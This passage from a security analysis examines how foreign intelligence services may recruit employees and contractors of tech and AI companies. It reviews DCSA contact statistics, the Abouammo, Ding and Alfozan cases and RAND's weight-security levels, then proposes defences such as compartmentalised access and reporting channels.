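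These results are a reason to doubt that a yearly slideshow will protect anyone from a handler, but recruitment differs from phishing. The hospital's employees had seconds to recognise a phishing email and avoid clicking. Someone approached by a false consultancy does no harm by reading the first message, and may do none by writing the first report, so she has weeks to remember her training. But by the time she remembers it, she may like the client and need the money.

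It is also more useful to count how many people tell somebody about a recruiter's message, and how soon, than to count clicks, because nobody can stop recruiters from sending messages. No published trial appears to show that Think Before You Link led more people to speak up, or to do so sooner. In January 2026 DCSA (2026) started its own campaign, "Your Work is Their Target", and urged companies to update their training. It is too early to know whether the campaign has worked.

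An employer could easily test whether a short briefing on consulting offers changes how many approaches staff report. It could give the briefing to half its departments and the usual course to the rest, then compare the number of reports over the following year. It could also test staff more directly by sending them fake consulting offers, much as employers send fake emails in phishing tests. But if the security office spent months pretending to befriend staff, they might stop telling it anything.

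Schultz's conduct showed that knowing the rules isn't enough. Training that describes what usually happens to people who spy, including the fear Christopher Boyce said he lived with, might do more good than another list of warning signs, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why people don't report

Some targets don't report an approach because they are embarrassed. A target who enjoyed the praise, or believed that a stranger found her attractive, would have to tell a colleague in the security office. Silence seems harmless if nothing came of the approach, but it leaves the office unaware that the same recruiter may be writing to her coworkers.

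Others fear for their job, their clearance or, like the State Department employee who wrote for Yeo, their pension. A freelance worker may have even more to lose, because a client can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason.

Accepting money makes an approach even harder to report. A target who has taken $400 has to explain why she took it. Each further payment gives her more to explain, so the pressure to stay silent is strongest on the people who could tell an investigator the most.

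People who report an approach may disclose only part of what happened, as Mallory did. Someone who thinks they may have broken the law would do better to see a lawyer before reporting than to give a false account.

Employers can remove some of these obstacles:

- They can ask people to report every unusual offer, much as the CIA did with foreign contacts in 1966, so that nobody has to accuse a client or confess to having been fooled.
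- They can say in advance what will happen to someone who reports late. No employer can promise to overlook the sale of secrets, but it can promise that writing a harmless report and owning up to it will not by itself cost anyone a job.
- They can tell the person what they found, as Google did with its engineer. People who hear nothing back may conclude that they wasted everyone's time.
- They can give contractors a named contact, and tell people who are leaving whom to call afterwards.

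Ouellette also wants employers to train hiring and business development staff, who deal with strangers all day and may never have thought of security as part of their job. NCSC suggests several people researchers can tell about an approach, including the campus police, the university's research security office, an appropriate professor and the local FBI office. Having a choice helps a target who is worried about her own supervisor. These measures are cheap and sensible, but experience and common sense support them more than trials do.

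### Counting suspicious contacts

American companies with access to classified information must report suspicious contacts to DCSA, which then decides whether each report describes a real attempt to obtain sensitive information or technology.

DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes DCSA's then director, David Cattler, as saying the agency had received over 32,000 reports in a year. For the fiscal year to September 2025, ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026) gives just over 22,000 reports and roughly 2,900 incidents. Key4biz reports that incidents rose about 7 per cent, which implies some 2,700 the year before.

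| Fiscal year | Suspicious-contact reports | Incidents DCSA identified | Incidents per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 32,000 | about 2,700 | 8 |
| 2025 | just over 22,000 | about 2,900 | 13 |

Reports fell by almost a third while incidents rose slightly. Companies may have become better at telling recruiters from nuisance contacts, but part of the fall may be a return to normal, because the number of reports was unusually high in 2024. It had been nearly 24,000 in 2021, according to HS Today's *Targeting U.S. Technologies*.

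Reports may also have fallen because companies changed what they forward. In 2021, a third of the attempts DCSA recorded were résumés, many from foreign students applying to do postgraduate research at universities involved in sensitive work. Most of these students presumably wanted a place to study. If universities stopped sending in every application, reports would fall sharply with recruiters just as active as before.

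The count of incidents also depends on judgement. Cattler said that 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports were serious, which is more than the 2,700 incidents implied for that year. Another official, in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, gave figures of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. Because officials of the same agency can differ by a thousand or more, a rise of 200 is weak evidence that incidents increased.

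It is also unclear how thoroughly DCSA can check contractors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency carries out less than 40 per cent of its required contractor inspections. Its computer system also lacks the analytic tools to spot risks and regional trends easily. GAO did not connect this with the fall in reports, but companies that DCSA rarely inspects may become less careful about reporting.

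In the report covering 2024, DCSA ranked résumé submissions first, with 28 per cent of attempts, and the exploitation of experts second, with 21 per cent. A year later, exploitation of experts came first, with 28 per cent. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* notes the same shift. If both percentages refer to incidents, approaches to experts rose by more than 40 per cent, from about 570 (21 per cent of 2,700) to about 810 (28 per cent of 2,900).

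That would fit the growth in paid consulting offers since 2004. The rise could also mean that people who had read the warnings were reporting offers they would once have deleted. DCSA's campaign cannot have caused the rise, because it began four months after the 2025 fiscal year ended. It may well affect the next figures, and a jump in reports would then partly reflect the campaign's success.

These numbers don't measure how many people went on to help a foreign service, and they cover only companies and universities that hold clearances. They would not normally include James Price, Owen or the former State Department official, or the staff of an AI company that does no classified work.

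## 2022 to 2026: AI companies become targets

The clearest case of a foreign government recruiting an employee of an American technology company comes from Twitter (now X). In August 2022, a jury convicted former employee Ahmad Abouammo of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have since charged an engineer with stealing Google's AI secrets, but that case does not show a foreign government cultivating an insider, as Abouammo's does.

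### Ahmad Abouammo and Twitter's user data

Twitter hired Abouammo, an American citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. FindLaw's *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo*, which reproduces a 2024 appeal ruling, describes how in June 2014 he arranged an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince.

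Binasaker first asked Abouammo to help get the prince's account verified. Then an employee of the prince's foundation asked him to deal with an account impersonating the prince. Both requests were an ordinary part of his job. At a meeting in London that December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. Binasaker later emailed Abouammo a dossier on the account.

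Abouammo began looking up the account in an internal tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help locate a person. He looked it up repeatedly until February 2015, when he also looked up an account suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. Two more payments of $100,000 followed, in July 2015 and January 2016, after Abouammo left Twitter to work as a consultant.

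Abouammo was not an engineer, but his partial access at Twitter was enough to help a government identify an anonymous critic. At his sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi Arabia had detained and tortured her brother, a humanitarian worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had since disappeared. Her testimony, as the appeal judges summarise it, shows what critics risked if they were identified, but it doesn't establish who identified her brother.

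Abouammo told the FBI that he had looked at the @mujtahidd account but passed nothing on, and that he had earned the money as a consultant. When agents asked for proof, he went upstairs, made a false invoice and emailed it to them while they waited. The trial judge found considerable circumstantial evidence that he had given Binasaker the data, but no direct evidence, since investigators never recovered the two men's encrypted messages.

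The jury found Abouammo guilty on six counts and not guilty on five, and he received 42 months in prison. The appeal court upheld his convictions but ordered a new sentence. In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction for the false invoice because prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco for something he did in Seattle. Prosecutors had made the same kind of mistake with Kevin Mallory. The ruling left Abouammo's convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent in place, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. He had left prison in June 2025.

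Abouammo also argued on appeal that Binasaker held no government post. The judges said this made no difference, because the evidence showed Abouammo knew he was working for the kingdom. An insider who deals with a foundation, an adviser or a friend of a ruling family may therefore still be a foreign government's agent under American law.

Abouammo also introduced a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, to Binasaker. According to the appeal ruling, Alzabarah repeatedly opened the @mujtahidd account after meeting Binasaker in May 2015, the month Abouammo left Twitter. When Twitter questioned Alzabarah about this, he and his family fled to Saudi Arabia, where he took a job with the prince's foundation. American prosecutors charged him in 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, but could not bring him to trial because he had fled. If the charge is right, the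 Saudis had a new source at Twitter almost as soon as Abouammo left.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, worked on the supercomputing systems the company uses for AI. According to the indictment, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

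Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer with Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he circulated a document boasting of experience with Google's computing platform and proposing to "replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he were at the office.

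In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the verdict on all seven espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria ruled that the evidence could not show that Ding, while he was copying files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting technical talent only in late 2023, after he had finished uploading.

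The trade-secret convictions remain, and Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, about twice the top of the recommended range of zero to six months. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions do not restore the espionage convictions. Some news reports are out of date. For example, an October Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, says Ding was convicted of giving the material to China.

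The public record does not show that anybody recruited him. He seems to have started copying weeks before his talks with Rongshu, and the accounts of the case include no handler, no payment from a Chinese service and no request for particular files. He may have had earlier conversations that investigators never found. But the simplest explanation is that he wanted to run an AI company and took his employer's technology to get a head start.

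Ding's lawyers argued at trial that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could see many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the defence, but if the lawyers were right about access, a foreign service could have obtained some of the same files through a contractor nobody thought had access to AI secrets.

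### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI put a camera in the room and called the FBI, whereas Twitter had confronted Alzabarah. According to the criminal complaint, as described in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, looking behind the television on 5 October. That day, security staff found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

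FBI agents arrested him on 8 or 9 October (reports differ), and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors have charged him only with using a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. A judge released him in November on a $1 million bond, and his trial should begin in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

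The allegations have grown since his arrest. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times. They said he had uploaded some to Dropbox and used AI to transcribe them, and that many contained "what may be trade secrets", according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

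Prosecutors also said he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, and had repeatedly asked one of OpenAI's AI tools about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. They added that a member of the Saudi military had paid for a flight for his wife and son after his arrest.

Some of this may have innocent explanations. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was well known among people who did business between Silicon Valley and the kingdom. The minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted, which does not suggest a secret meeting. A relative or friend could have paid for the flight. It is harder to think of a good reason for asking about the ministry's private meetings while allegedly recording other people's private meetings.

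But Alfozan's contact with officials doesn't show that any of them asked him to record anything, and the public allegations don't include such a request or any payment. His lawyers say the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge.

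The recorder is weak evidence of who, if anyone, was behind it. OpenAI called it sophisticated, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, but it was built around a thumb-sized development board of the kind hobbyists use. An intelligence service might have supplied something better, or might have preferred a device that nobody could trace to it. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly obtained source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).

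### Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's chips are used to train many of the most capable AI models, and American law restricts their sale to China. *Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 senators questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to the article, American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Reuters could not reach her for comment.

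Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy and had never given her sensitive information about Nvidia, as Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports. He said they met in 2023, began the relationship in the second half of 2024 and ended it early in 2026. He did not tell Nvidia's board. He resigned when the affair became public, but the board reinstated him after President Trump intervened.

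American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Huang accepted that computers containing Nvidia's chips had reached China, but said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible.

He learned of the American investigation "sometime in 2024", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, while the affair was still going on. If Alice Huang was trying to protect the sales, she had failed by then. But the end of the sales is weak evidence about her intentions or the affair's influence on Jensen Huang, because he testified that Nvidia's top lawyer had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list.

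American officials do not appear to have published the evidence for their accusation. Senator John Kennedy told Huang that Chinese intelligence sometimes uses intermediaries who don't announce themselves. Jun Wei Yeo's case shows that this happens, but it doesn't show that Alice Huang had any connection with intelligence. Even if the accusation is right, the affair is a poor guide to how services recruit people with partial access, because a chief executive can see almost everything his company does, and a foreign government might want him more for his influence over sales than for information.

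### How much recruitment is proven

The table shows where each matter stood in early December 2026.

| Person and company | Evidence of cultivation by a foreign government | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | A watch, requests and $300,000 from a Saudi prince's adviser | Foreign-agent and fraud convictions stand; false-invoice conviction reversed |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Alleged | Charged in 2019 after fleeing to Saudi Arabia |
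| Linwei Ding, Google | None shown | Trade-secret convictions under appeal; espionage convictions overturned |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Contact with Saudi officials alleged, but no request or payment | Pleaded not guilty to a recording charge |
| Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia's chief executive | Alleged by officials, denied by Beijing | No reported spying charge; chip-smuggling investigations continue |

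None of the cases so far proves that a foreign service recruited an employee or contractor of an AI company. Only Abouammo's case has led to a conviction for working for a foreign government, but he worked for a social media company in 2014 and 2015, and his contact was a royal adviser who may never have belonged to an intelligence service. The Google engineer who reported a woman he met at a New York gym may well have been the target of a recruitment attempt, but any attempt failed.

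There could still be recruits whom nobody has caught. Some of the spies in PERSEREC's database went undetected for decades, and AI companies have held secrets of this value for only a few years. A company that discovers a recruit may also dismiss the person quietly, as the CIA once did, because publicity could frighten customers.

Foreign governments can also learn about AI without recruiting an agent, by hacking a company or letting a domestic firm hire its engineers. A well-paid job offer is legal, and the engineer who accepts it brings knowledge that a handler could not fully extract in meetings. People in the industry change jobs often, and companies already accuse one another of benefiting. According to the Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI and Apple are in court over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs, and xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI.

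### What officials and security firms say

Public warnings about AI companies began well before these arrests. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an inquiry by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies. People inside the leading AI companies told the firm that colleagues worked on laptops in a nearby Starbucks, and that a security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model looked like his company's. Neither account proves theft, but the official's reasoning was poor, since a thief has good reason to hide what he took. Gladstone's technology chief said American work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but gave no example in the article. The State Department, which had worked with Gladstone, said the firm's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

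On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies should do more to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies building the most advanced models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat.

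Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) gives no example from the hearing of an AI employee being recruited. The article's examples are past thefts of data on military aircraft and recent accusations of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Any customer with enough accounts can do this. Cilluffo's argument is therefore mostly about motive, which is a sensible reason to protect the companies but doesn't show how often anyone has tried to recruit their staff.

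After Alfozan's arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". His statement describes the bureau's effort and isn't evidence of how many spies it has found.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, says he is 90 per cent certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI companies, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, which reports no evidence for the figure. The probability could be that high even if each employee were very unlikely to be a spy. If the companies together employ 10,000 people, and each has an independent chance of 1 in 4,300 of working for a foreign service, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (4,299/4,300)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. Coxon could therefore easily be right, and a manager would still have almost no reason to suspect any particular colleague.

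Several of the experts quoted after Alfozan's arrest have a financial interest in the subject. Randy Watt, who runs a consulting firm that conducts security and threat assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". The article gives no basis for his estimate. Aviv Nahum heads Above Security, a startup that sells AI tools for detecting insider risk. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, invests in Nahum's company.

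They may still be right. Nahum said companies tend to verify someone's identity and then trust whatever that person does next, so they can miss a threat that develops later. Gradual recruitment is one such threat. Abouammo, for example, had been at Twitter for about a year when he met Binasaker. Supporting Watt's claim would require a count of hidden spies.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI has trained its staff to expect approaches from competitors and foreign states. Besides the story of the spy at the playground, the training includes one about an American diplomat in Russia who turned away a blonde woman when she came to his hotel room with champagne. The spies then sent a red-haired woman, and later a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

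Seduction does happen, but nothing in Abouammo's or Ding's case resembles this story. An employee who remembers the champagne might not connect it to a customer's request for help with an account. A company could just as easily use Abouammo's case in training, since it is in court records and shows staff how requests can begin within their normal duties.

Companies have also tightened office security and hired former intelligence and counterintelligence officers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published that November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. At Meta, the building that houses the main AI laboratory is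 closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that include monitoring its own employees.

Nvidia has set up a committee on national security and export rules, and three senior posts covering compliance, security and intelligence. It announced these changes after the affair.

Restricting access to meeting rooms might have helped in Alfozan's case, since, according to the complaint, he was not authorised to attend the meetings held where the recorder was found. It would not have stopped Ding, who uploaded files from inside Google's network, or Abouammo, who used a tool that Twitter had given him. Twitter needed to ask why an employee who looked after celebrities was repeatedly opening an anonymous critic's private details.

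Anthropic gave some of the firmest evidence that people are trying to infiltrate AI companies. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it listed its shares in November, the company said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the claim about past attempts deserves more weight than an anecdote from a training session.

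However, companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and the passage Constantin quotes includes neither the number of applicants nor who sent them. Some may have worked for a foreign state, while others may have wanted only the salary, or a job that their real record would not have got them.

OpenAI also tells employees to wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case somebody has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. This precaution is reasonable, but it treats cleaners and cooks as a possible threat, when a recruiter who wanted a photograph of a whiteboard might approach them first. They need to know how to recognize an approach and whom to tell at least as much as the engineers do.

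## 2024 to 2026: protecting contractors with partial access to AI systems

A cleaner at an AI company can see a whiteboard but normally cannot see a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. Several later studies build on RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights by an American research organisation. The report cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

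### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing an employee, extorting one and getting a trained candidate hired. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Only two specialised in insider threats, though, and estimates of what human intelligence operations could achieve varied widely.

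The researchers then defined five security levels according to the attackers a company wants to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | An example of what it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Regular training for all staff |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Screening every six months for anyone who can reach the weights |
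| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the places that store weights |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them and reduces the number of people with access. No more than 100 people may run their own programs on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes out. No more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, only 20 may copy them, and outside services get no access.

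Some experts insisted that weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Limits on output make the exact number less important. RAND suggests limiting an approved researcher to one gigabyte a month, and estimates that some leading models are a terabyte or larger. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to smuggle out a terabyte. RAND advises companies to assume that a tenth of the data might be enough, but even that would take more than eight years.

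In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that "sophisticated insiders" were outside the scope of its security standard because defending against them would take more investment than it had yet managed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the report, gives people working with a state's intelligence service as an example of such insiders. Anthropic's admission is credible because the company had no obvious reason to make its security sound worse than it was.

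*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three, while SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. These are expert estimates, and no company has yet reached these levels. In the meantime, a company that wants to protect its contractors from foreign intelligence services has to rely heavily on the simpler measures of limiting what each contractor can reveal and finding out early when a foreign service approaches one.

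### What different contractors can see

Know-how can leak in a conversation, unlike model weights, which fill terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. Experts consulted for the report considered human intelligence a highly feasible way for attackers at every level to obtain this knowledge. According to RAND's summary of the report, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it, so a monthly data allowance does not protect it.

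Contractors hold fragments of this knowledge. The table describes typical duties, though companies divide the work in different ways.

| Role | What the person can see | What it could add to a wider picture | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data annotator, who writes or grades example answers | Tasks, grading rules and some of the model's answers | Which skills the developer is trying to improve | Tasks without project names; access that ends with the batch |
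| Contracted safety tester | An unreleased model's answers and failures | Its abilities, its weak points and perhaps its release date | Access only to assigned tests; logs of questions and answers; a named security contact |
| Outside evaluator | Test results and sometimes internal documents | How close a model is to a dangerous ability, and how well its safeguards work | A secure place to read documents; disclosure of other clients; a right to publish conclusions |
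| Data-centre technician | Machines, cabling and maintenance schedules | The size of a computing cluster and when it will be ready | Work in pairs on sensitive machines; checks on devices entering and leaving |
| Office services | Rooms, screens, visitors and who meets whom | Names of projects and people, and signs of a deadline | Clear screens and whiteboards; the same briefing and reporting route as employees |

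The tester's job is probably the second most sensitive of the five, after the evaluator's. Some testers use versions of a model without its usual safety filters, because the developer wants to know what the model could do if those filters failed. Delaney and colleagues want companies to count the employees and contractors who can access these versions.

Anthropic was internally using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, anyone who could confirm that the model existed knew something valuable, even if they had never used it.

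Contractors who each reveal nothing secret could together give a foreign intelligence service a fair account of a developer's next model. For example, a cover company might commission "market reports" from ten annotators and learn that their batches had all moved from school chemistry to laboratory procedures in the same month. A technician could add that a new cluster would be ready in May. Each annotator might reasonably think that her work reveals nothing, and she could be right about a single batch of chemistry questions.

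### With 2,000 contractors or 200

Suppose a foreign service has a 0.05 per cent chance of recruiting each contractor, independently of the others. This rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. The chance that the service recruits at least one contractor is then about 63 per cent if there are 2,000 contractors (1 − 0.9995^2,000) and about 10 per cent if there are 200 (1 − 0.9995^200).

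Careful selection could also cut the risk of having at least one recruit among 2,000 people to 10 per cent, but only if it made each person ten times less likely to be a recruit. No known screening method comes close to that, and because recruits are so rare, nearly everyone a test flagged would be innocent.

Limiting access to fewer people may reduce the risk less than it appears to. If a service knows that only 200 people have what it wants, it can put ten times as much effort into each. If this raised each person's chance of being recruited to 0.5 per cent, the risk of at least one recruitment would be back at 63 per cent. But the service has to find out who the 200 are, and a company can brief and support 200 people much better than 2,000.

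Limiting what each person sees helps even if the number of people stays the same. Suppose the company divides a project into four parts and its 2,000 contractors into four groups of 500, each of which sees one part. The chance of at least one recruit is still 63 per cent, but the chance of a recruit in any one group is 22 per cent, and the chance of a recruit in every group is 0.22^4, or about 0.2 per cent. If an intelligence service does recruit someone, it will probably get a quarter of the project instead of all of it.

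Real recruits are not independent in this way. One can lead to another, as when Ahmad Abouammo introduced a Twitter colleague to his Saudi contact. An intelligence service that has three parts of a project will also look especially hard for someone with the fourth, and it may be able to guess the missing part. Still, companies are worst at identifying untrustworthy contractors, and they can divide their information without doing so.

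### Limiting what one person can do

Under a need-to-know rule, contractors see only what their current task requires. Their access is time-limited and expires when the task ends unless somebody renews it. RAND includes periodic renewal of access in SL3, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the main principle for protecting know-how.

Support for both comes from expert judgement and long practice in defence, since nobody has published a trial in an AI company. In Abouammo's case, if Twitter's internal tool had shown him only the prominent accounts he looked after, he could not have opened an anonymous critic's details. But the rule can go wrong if renewal is slow, because a tester who has to wait a week for access may borrow a colleague's account, and then the logs no longer show who looked at what.

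Two-person approval means that nobody can take a sensitive step alone. RAND calls for it on changes to security-critical code, and for approval by several people whenever someone copies the full weights. Nuclear weapons crews have long worked under a two-person rule, and it also works well when a technician wants to remove a disk from a server. The person requesting approval should not choose the approver, because a recruited insider could pick a friend. Two-person approval does not stop a tester from telling a friendly client what she remembers.

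A reporting channel is more useful for conversations. RAND wants companies to make it "very easy and blameless" to report a lost or stolen device. A company that already does this for laptops could handle reports of strange consulting offers the same way. Delaney and colleagues say a developer should describe to regulators, among other things, its confidential channels for employees who believe somebody is targeting them.

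Contractors need to be able to use the same channel without going through a supplier first. Otherwise, a tester such as Owen, the fictional freelancer with the persistent project manager, might have to tell the agency that decides whether he works next month. The channel should also accept late reports.

There is little evidence that such reporting routes work. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases involving convicted employees who took data. This is a reason to make it easy for colleagues to raise concerns, but the figure comes from defence cases and doesn't show whether contractors will report offers they are tempted to accept.

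### Outside work, pay and the end of a contract

Many contractors need more than one client, so a ban on outside consulting would be unfair, and contractors would probably ignore it. A disclosure rule would be less restrictive. Before accepting AI-related work, the contractor tells the developer who the client is, what the work covers and who will pay. If the client won't provide that information, the contractor has a useful warning before starting the work.

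Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a related idea in American arms-export rules, under which certain employers may screen foreign staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These can include continuing business or financial ties. Court cases give another reason for a disclosure rule, since Korbein Schultz and the people who wrote for Jun Wei Yeo all began with outside writing. No study shows that disclosure would have stopped them, and Schultz ignored a rule he had signed. A disclosure rule is more likely to help an honest contractor who is unsure about a client, but only if the developer answers within a day or two and doesn't treat every second job as disloyalty.

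Fair pay is an attractive remedy, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The closest evidence is that many convicted spies, mostly from defence and intelligence, had histories of debt and resentment. If an annotator earns $20 an hour, a cover company's offer of $400 for a report is worth 20 hours' pay. If the developer doubled her rate, the report would still be worth ten hours' pay. She would need the money less, but the offer would still be attractive.

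How companies treat contractors may matter as much as how much they pay them. A contractor who gets paid on time, knows when the work will end and can complain to somebody has fewer grievances for a handler to sympathise with. Nobody is likely to prove that these conditions prevent espionage, but companies have good reasons to provide them even if they don't.

Contractors still remember what they learned when their contracts end, and several offenders in Herbig's data relied on such memories. A developer should close a departing contractor's accounts the same day, pay the last invoice promptly and explain in plain language what remains confidential. If a developer dismisses 300 testers in one afternoon by automated email, a recruiter will be able to approach many people who need work and feel little loyalty to the developer.

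### When a supplier employs the contractor

Data annotators, technicians and cleaners who work for AI developers are often employed by a separate contracting firm, so each company may see only some of the warning signs. For example, the contracting firm might know that a worker has complained about unpaid overtime, while the developer knows that the same person opened 40 files unrelated to the task. Either fact could be innocent, so each company might dismiss the one it knows.

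A sensible division of duties gives each firm those it can carry out. The supplier checks identity, pays people properly and passes on serious concerns. The developer decides what each person can see, keeps the logs, runs the reporting channel and tells the supplier when an assignment carries unusual risk. The two firms need to agree beforehand who will speak to a contractor after an approach, so that she doesn't have to explain herself twice to people who disagree.

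Under RAND's standard for SL3, a supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material should be as secure as the developer. That may be expensive for a small firm. A 2024 commission cited by INSA found that the number of small businesses in the American defence industry had fallen by 40 per cent over ten years, under economic pressure and growing regulatory requirements. AI developers could drive away good suppliers in the same way, or end up with suppliers who comply on paper without improving their security. Developers would avoid some of this by paying for the extra security.

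Organisations also have reason to ask who owns their suppliers. RAND describes how an investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to an organisation's systems. This could happen without anyone in the supplier's office doing anything wrong, and training would not help an annotator notice it.

Some exposures have nothing to do with recruitment. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. In 2026, news reports described access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor and an exposure at Mercor, a firm that supplies data work to AI developers. Neither incident is evidence that a foreign service recruited a contractor. Both are reasons to secure suppliers' systems, but treating suppliers' staff as suspects in response would be a mistake.

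### Who may work on the models

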